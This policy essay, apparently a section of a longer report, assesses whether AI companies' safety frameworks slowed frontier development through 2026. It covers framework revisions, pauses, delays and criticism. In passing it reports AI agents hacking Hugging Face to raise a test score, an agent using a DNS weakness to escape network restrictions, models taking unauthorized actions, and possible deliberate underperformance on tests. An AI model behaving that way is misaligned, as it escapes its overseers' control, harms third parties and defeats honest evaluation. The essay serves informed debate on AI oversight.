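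There is strong evidence that rules on weapons states think they need hold better when they also bind rivals. The United States left its missile defense treaty with Russia in 2002 over missiles from North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles broke down after Russian violations, and both sides had complained that it did not bind China. States withdrew from the landmine ban because they feared Russia, which never joined it. But Norway stayed in the ban, and the submarine rule failed even though it bound all the main rivals. Binding a rival helps little unless the other side can detect cheating and respond to it.

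A rule may license a weapon by creating an approved class whose makers profit from it. This explanation has the weakest support, and it partly conflicts with Crootof, who finds that narrow bans succeed more often. Some states may agree to a ban only if it exempts certain weapons. Australia made sure that the cluster munition ban would exempt its SMArt artillery shells, and the laser ban left armies free to buy lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Such exemptions would do harm later if the makers and owners of approved weapons resisted stricter rules. The failed cluster munition protocol of 2011 is limited evidence of this. The United States supported the protocol, which would have let it keep its newer weapons, but the governments that backed it had opposed a ban before it was drafted, so their support does not show that an approved class creates new opponents of stricter rules.

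## Have AI companies' safety frameworks slowed anything down?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the earliest AI safety framework, a Responsible Scaling Policy that obliged it to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Later that year Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both paused training anyway, so judging the frameworks' effect means separating what they required from what the companies chose to do.

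### How a framework works

Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company should have certain safeguards in place. The best example is biological weapons, where Anthropic has gone through almost the whole procedure.

The company first sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the point where a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

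Anthropic then tests its models against the threshold. Quick tests of biological knowledge can show that a weak model falls below it. Recent Claude models pass most of these tests, so the results no longer show whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Because the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof matters a great deal. From October 2024 the policy placed it on Anthropic, which had to show that a model was well short of the threshold or add safeguards.

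Anthropic calls the safeguards for this threshold AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening. They also include security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, so it switched them on and released the model the same day. The company met its security standard, but eight days earlier it had made that standard easier to meet by revising its policy to no longer require protection against some insiders with access to its systems.

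Anthropic has never publicly reached the point where it lacked a required safeguard. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy as saying that the company would then have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models." Under the 2026 version, Anthropic can go ahead if it explains in a published Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve it.

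### From one company's policy to an industry practice

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both "within a few months," which understates the gap for Google DeepMind, whose framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind also published four days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul, so it had another reason to have a framework ready.

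At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was the closest the industry had come to a shared condition for stopping. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body could enforce them.

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, covers three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels, issued version 3.1 of its framework in 2026. Anthropic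 had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, according to its own list of policies.

All three companies have made their strictness depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It is reasonable for a company to want this, since states also keep rules better when the rules bind their rivals. However, a treaty lists its members and usually gives them some way to check on each other, whereas these clauses let each company judge for itself whether its competitors' carelessness justifies relaxing its own safeguards.

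### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The fullest scoring of the frameworks comes from researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores.

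Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies therefore can't use the excuse that these better commitments are not yet feasible, because at least one company had already made each of them.

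The gap was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, where the combined best practice would score 75 percent and the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. No company scored above 25 percent for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most described thresholds with words that can't be measured, such as "severe." On pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate," so a company could keep its promise without ever pausing.

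Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, so their scores don't show whether a company did more or less than it promised. They also took their criteria from earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos, and different criteria could have produced different totals. The comparison between companies is more reliable than the absolute scores because the same criteria applied to every company.

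The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly found that companies' safety commitments had expanded but were still mostly voluntary, and that there was little evidence of how well they worked. It also noted that several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. OpenAI, for instance, did this with its ChatGPT agent that July.

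These safeguards are the best evidence that the frameworks changed what companies did. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and that some other companies followed with similar ones. Anthropic has a stake in this claim, and a company would have commercial reasons to stop its product from explaining how to spread a disease even without a framework. But the timing fits its account, since the safeguards took effect when a test result triggered them. They changed what users could get from the models more than how quickly the models were released. Anthropic also says the costs were reasonable, so ASL-3 did little to test whether the company would accept a costly limit.

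### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

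Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show convincingly that a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards that later thresholds would require. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help.

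The last of these reasons explains why the promise had become hard to keep, but it doesn't show that the promise was wrong. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if nobody could build the safeguard.

Anthropic's argument about competition is better. It writes that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Whether this is right depends on how quickly rivals would fill the gap left by a pause and how much Anthropic improves their behavior by developing frontier models itself. The company had no direct evidence on either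 point and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, much as the Pentagon in 2017 abandoned a limit on cluster munitions that was about to take effect. In its defense, the company did so openly. It says it rejected the option of keeping the promise but defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Such an empty promise would have been worse than an open withdrawal, since outsiders would have gone on relying on it.

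Some commitments to delay survived in an appendix. They cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Both conditions are hard to meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unlikely. The second condition fails if even one competitor with such a model can't make that argument.

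Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause and put more weight on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments." Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. These measures could make the company's decisions easier to criticize, but they do not specify when it should pause.

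### Changes that a reader could miss

Anthropic announced its policy change, but companies also revise their frameworks in ways they do not point out. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of each material change.

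Companies had published accounts of eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. Readers could not have identified 64 percent of these changes from the accounts. For 34 percent of the changes, the company mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it, and for another 30 percent it mentioned neither. Google DeepMind, for instance, had once defined a threshold for AI research as a model that sped up progress substantially, for example by doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate. It removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

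Seventy-five percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Companies did not identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. The 75 percent figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened 30 commitments and strengthened 2, while Google DeepMind's latest revision weakened 6 and strengthened 10.

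Anthropic's version 3.0 was the largest revision in the study, with 86 material changes. It weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one. Its announcement explained the main change at length but left out many smaller ones, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

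Zhu used a Claude model to help with the coding and other Claude models to test it, but no other person checked it. The testing models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether a company had announced them. The finding that companies mostly loosened existing commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes they failed to disclose. Zhu also warns that an undisclosed change is not evidence of a motive to hide it.

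A company can change its framework before the framework ever forces a hard decision. Anthropic's 34 percent, the highest score in the 2025 scoring, was for a document it has since replaced. A weaker text doesn't prove that a company trained its models any faster.

### What companies held back, and why

Companies have held back a model or added safeguards to one several times since 2025. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the text of the frameworks and the reasons the companies gave.

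| When | What the company did | Reason it gave | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out help with weapons | Yes, but no known delay |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations | The model's hacking ability | Apparently not |
| August 2026 | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training | Its models had broken into another company's systems | No sign of it |
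| Summer 2026 | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Its models had taken unauthorized actions in tests | No sign of it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its newest models for eleven days | An agent had escaped its test environment | Possibly |
| September 2026 | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behavior | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment | No |

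Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company keeping a finished model from the public. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, so the public waited about two months. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. But the thresholds in version 3.0 covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, not hacking as such. Anthropic seems to have restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgment, outside its written procedure for such decisions.

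Governments can also hold back a model that a company is willing to sell. The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then also restricted OpenAI's, according to the newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh 2026). If that account is right, Anthropic's framework had allowed the release of models that officials wanted to stop.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

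In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. These were probably the same pause, since KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts a September pause as the second in three months.

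Anthropic disclosed its own pause around the start of September. One of the incidents behind it occurred during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. More than 1,100 employees of the leading companies had meanwhile signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry see the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible. These pressures could explain both pauses even if the frameworks had no effect.

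OpenAI paused frontier model training again after September 20. An AI agent whose task involved searching for information had tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then used a weakness in DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers, to get past the network restrictions and reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an automated monitor raised an alarm within fifteen minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run involved, even though that run already penalized models for such escapes. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause ended on October 1.

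This is the only pause that OpenAI's framework may have required. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it titled its statement on the pause "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities." But the company linked the pause to the escape. If the "Critical" threshold had been the reason, OpenAI would probably have paused when a model reached it, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

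On September 28, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The statement did not link the bar to any threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so outsiders could not tell what the model would have to do to pass.

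OpenAI wrote new rules after it had paused. The same day, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which holds that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. In November it set out safeguards for research, internal use and release (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under a safety framework, a company is supposed to decide in advance what would make it stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

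A defender of the frameworks could argue that the frameworks prepared companies to pause by getting them to hire people to look for dangerous behavior and by making it normal for a company to say that a model was not safe enough. This is plausible but hard to confirm. Some of the most important tools are newer than the frameworks and were developed in response to the incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI added monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within thirty minutes.

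### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that there had been no security incident, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some model launches and would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

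The conditions for delay in version 3.0 did not require this slowdown, because Anthropic had no clear lead and had not said that all its competitors were safer. The company slowed down on its own nine months after arguing that it could not promise to pause alone. These positions are compatible, because a company can accept a six-week delay that it chooses and can end when it likes, while the old promise could have required a delay of any length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

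Outsiders also could not tell how much difference the delay made. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that an employee might expose a false claim this public. That is a fair reason to believe that the delay happened, but it doesn't show what the schedule would have been without it.

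Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, which may be right for Anthropic's position against its rivals, but the effect on the world as a whole looks much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might speed up its own development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is probably small because the company's research continued while the large training run waited.

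The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would slow the use of AI in AI research, and would do so again with every new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over that research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. According to the paper, the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates depend on one forecasting model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so neither independently confirms the other.

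## Do the frameworks make racing look acceptable?

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's promise to pause never stopped a training run before the company withdrew it in February 2026. Some critics think safety frameworks do harm, rather than merely failing to help. They argue that a company that publishes a framework presents the danger of AI as something it can manage, and that this reassures officials, investors, employees and the public. These groups then press less hard for a halt, the critics say, so development goes faster than it would have without the framework. Jochnick and Normand's complaint about the laws of war has the same structure. Each step in the critics' argument is a claim about what people believed or did, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

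### Pauses agreed in advance

Early supporters of the frameworks offered them as a way to get a pause. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none did. That September, the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) revealed that it had helped Anthropic write its policy and outlined how such policies should work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

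A month later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called these policies "pauses done right." Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would make it safe to resume, and could ask companies to commit to that condition now. A company also gives up less by promising to stop if a later test shows danger than by stopping today.

Paul Christiano, who founded the organization that ARC Evals belonged to, expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely and wrote that he would have serious reservations about them otherwise. He granted that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he saw the policies as a good compromise with people who were less worried.

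Even the name "responsible scaling policy" was contentious. The Federation of American Scientists preferred OpenAI's term, "preparedness framework," because "responsible scaling" presupposes that companies will keep building larger models.

Hubinger's argument depended on companies keeping their promises until a test forced them to stop development, and Anthropic did not keep its promises. Christiano's prediction has held up better, since California and New York now require frontier companies to publish frameworks and follow them.

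Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and explained why it had given up the promise. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky thought the old policy put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. If the company had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it might have been forced into a commercially devastating slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

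His account still points to a flaw in agreeing on pauses in advance. The more a company would lose if its tests found danger, the stronger its incentive to conclude that they found none. A strict condition for stopping can therefore produce the false assurance that critics fear, unless someone outside the company judges whether a model meets it.

### The confidence that frameworks imply

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It appeared in a series that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, publishes for its staff's personal views. All five companies work mainly by listing the dangers they can foresee and setting thresholds for them. The reviewers wanted each company to estimate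 the total risk it creates, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to state how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards. None of the frameworks includes a process for estimating probabilities, whereas NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

Collman and colleagues insert the words they think are missing from the frameworks to show how the wording overstates what companies know. Google DeepMind writes that it will apply safeguards to models "reaching" a threshold, which they change to models "assessed as" reaching it. The difference matters because a test shows only the least that a model can do. Testers may fail to draw out some abilities, and a capable model might deliberately do badly.

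They also found that Anthropic had dropped a commitment, made in its 2023 policy, to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic was the only one of the five companies that had ever promised to prepare for a pause.

Collman and colleagues do not think these gaps are accidental. They expect an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether frontier companies should exist, so companies have strong reasons not to make one.

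This is good evidence of what the frameworks leave out, but weaker evidence that they reassure anyone, because the reviewers studied the documents and not their readers. Someone who learns from a framework that a chatbot might help a novice make a biological weapon could easily become more worried. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, which does not present the danger as small. The more plausible worry is that a framework persuades readers that responsible people have the danger under control, which could weaken the demand for a halt even among readers who think the danger is large.

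### Selling shares in a safety company

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, first presents safety as a feature of how the company governs itself. On the cover, Anthropic describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. Such a corporation must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The cover also introduces the trust that elects most of the board and whose own members have no financial stake in the company.

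The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing come later and fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that this section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also admits that competition to build the best models could make their abilities outpace its safety measures.

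Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic acknowledges concern about existential risk among its own staff. The company says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic does not seem to be trying to hide the danger in its filing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a blogger who follows the industry, concludes that the company still played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz notes that existential risk comes up only briefly and that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. A filing can disclose a danger and still play it down, because a long list of risks makes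 human extinction one item among many. Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors find it harder to sue over a loss they were warned about, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers thought prudent than of what persuaded anyone to buy shares.

On November 18, the day before the shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it races to build AI that can improve itself. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company." "Quietly" is fair for many of the smaller changes, but Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause.

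More than 1,000 people signed, including the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur known for wanting AI to advance faster. The signatories agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved, but they can't all object to it for hindering a halt, because not all of them want one.

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest share sale in history, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). Investors' doubts about safety did not stop the sale, but this doesn't show that safety branding made it succeed. Anthropic had abandoned its best-known safety promise nine months earlier. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said at the time that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.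 If that branding had been what attracted investors, its loss would probably have hurt the sale. Elon Musk's company xAI also raised about $10 billion in mid-2025, when its framework was still a draft made up largely of placeholders. Investors seem willing to finance frontier AI with very little assurance about safety.

Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, whose office advises the city's pension funds, was not reassured either. He urged Anthropic to postpone its IPO until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*).

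### Why employees stay

In October 2026 the newsletter Transformer published an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies by Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. In the letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety efforts "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race," partly because safety can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not condemn those who stay, and acknowledged that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has an interest in their decision, since LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is trying to hire people like them.

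Bengio's complaint is milder than MIRI's. He does not argue that safety work speeds up the race, and safety work that fails to slow it enough may still slow it a little. His call for people to leave the companies makes the most sense if staying helps the companies more than it restrains them, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a different account from the critics of why people stay. He said that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). In an interview that Bengio quotes, he described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among his former colleagues, who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of disaster. If Coxon is right, these employees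 don't feel reassured but stay because they think the race will continue without them, which they could believe whether or not their employer had a framework.

Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, gave a similar explanation in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would harm it too much. The employees' open letter to the US government also suggests that many of them were not reassured.

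People who resign in public are a poor sample, however, because colleagues who feel reassured have no reason to write about it. A reputation for safety may also matter more when people choose an employer than after years of working there. Anthropic has probably recruited some researchers who would have refused to work for a company that took the danger less seriously. Nobody has published evidence of how many there are or what they would have done instead.

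### Officials and the public

When frameworks were less than a year old, the Federation of American Scientists warned that developers who appear safety-conscious could make regulation seem less necessary, but it still judged the frameworks "net-positive." The warning was reasonable, but the federation did not name an official who had dropped a proposal because a company had a framework.

Since then, lawmakers have written laws that rely on the companies' frameworks, which suggests that they found them at least somewhat credible. But Gallagher attributes this reliance to politics, since passing any law meant working with the industry's existing approach. If that is right, legislators accepted the frameworks because they had little choice, and the laws don't show that the frameworks reassured them.

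Anthropic does not expect its views on safety to calm officials. In its share filing, it warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of those views (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It had reason to worry, because in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

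Anthropic's own warnings gave some state officials a reason to question it. Just before its share sale, officials from five states led by Democrats pressed the company to explain how it could warn of catastrophe and go public at the same time (东方财富网, *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度*, 2026).

Americans' concern about AI barely changed as frameworks spread, though it should have fallen if frameworks reassured the public. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published the first framework. It was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, by which time a dozen companies had frameworks.

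Public concern about AI rose sharply before the frameworks existed and stayed high while companies adopted them. This counts against the simple claim that the frameworks reassured the public. They may still have had a smaller reassuring effect, because concern might have kept rising if companies had promised nothing. Moreover, Pew's question is about AI in daily life, and few respondents are likely to have heard of a capability threshold.

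A poll on advanced AI in particular is harder to interpret. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Critics can read this as demand for a halt, but a framework promises roughly the same wait for proof of safety, so some of these people might be satisfied by a company that claimed to have that proof.

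Researchers could test this with an experiment like the Dutch one on military intervention. They would describe a company's framework to a random half of respondents, then ask everyone whether they support a halt. No one seems to have published such an experiment on AI frameworks.

### Was a halt available?

Calls to slow development grew louder after companies adopted frameworks. The 2023 open letter came mostly from outsiders, while in 2026 the companies' own employees were asking for a way to slow down. The hacking incidents in the summer of 2026 probably explain much of the change. The pressure might have been even greater without frameworks, but nothing in the record shows this.

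There is even less evidence that frameworks made development faster. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the November statement, describes a vicious cycle in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, in which weaker safety commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments again. The argument isn't backed by measurements. It is also somewhat at odds with the charge that frameworks make racing look acceptable, because weakening a commitment can speed up development only if the commitment was holding a company back.

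Collman and colleagues complain that Anthropic has never published an estimate showing that its work reduces risk on balance. The demand is fair, since Anthropic justifies its existence by claiming that it does. Critics also have not published an estimate of how much the frameworks speed up the race.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, sets out the case for holding back in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He distinguishes the ability to build AI safely from the abilities to measure its risks and to stop or slow down when safety requires it. Because safety research takes time, he argues, people who admit that survival might require a slowdown but reject one anyway are in effect planning to die. He wants governments to start "building the brakes" so that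 they can stop development if the evidence gets worse.

Carlsmith also expects restraint to be difficult and sometimes harmful. A badly designed slowdown could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He is somewhat more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, but fairly pessimistic about both.

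If Carlsmith is right about these obstacles, a halt was unlikely between 2023 and 2026 with or without frameworks, so the frameworks can't have done much to prevent one. Defenders of nuclear arms control make the same argument about abolition during the Cold War. The argument becomes less convincing as a halt becomes more feasible, because the reassurance frameworks provide could then prevent one. Frameworks may have helped companies measure risk by giving them a reason to test for dangerous abilities. They have done much less to create ways of stopping development, since a company's promise to stop gives nobody the power to stop its rivals.

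### A standard for critics

In 2023 Christiano also hoped that published policies would give outsiders something to argue about and improve, and they have. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares what AI companies do with what they promised. Gallagher uses its findings to describe several apparent breaches of those promises. Without published policies, critics could only have called the same conduct careless.

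OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its hacking ability "High". Under the company's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, and Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear.

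The same month, Google released an updated reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a difficult test. Google had promised new evaluations for any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that the company had done further tests.

The criteria for British arms exports gave campaigners similar grounds for complaint, but those campaigners could take the government to court. No independent body could settle the disputes over OpenAI's and Google's models before they went on sale. Both companies also defended themselves with the same frameworks critics accused them of breaching, by offering a narrower reading of the rule or pointing to tests they had already done.

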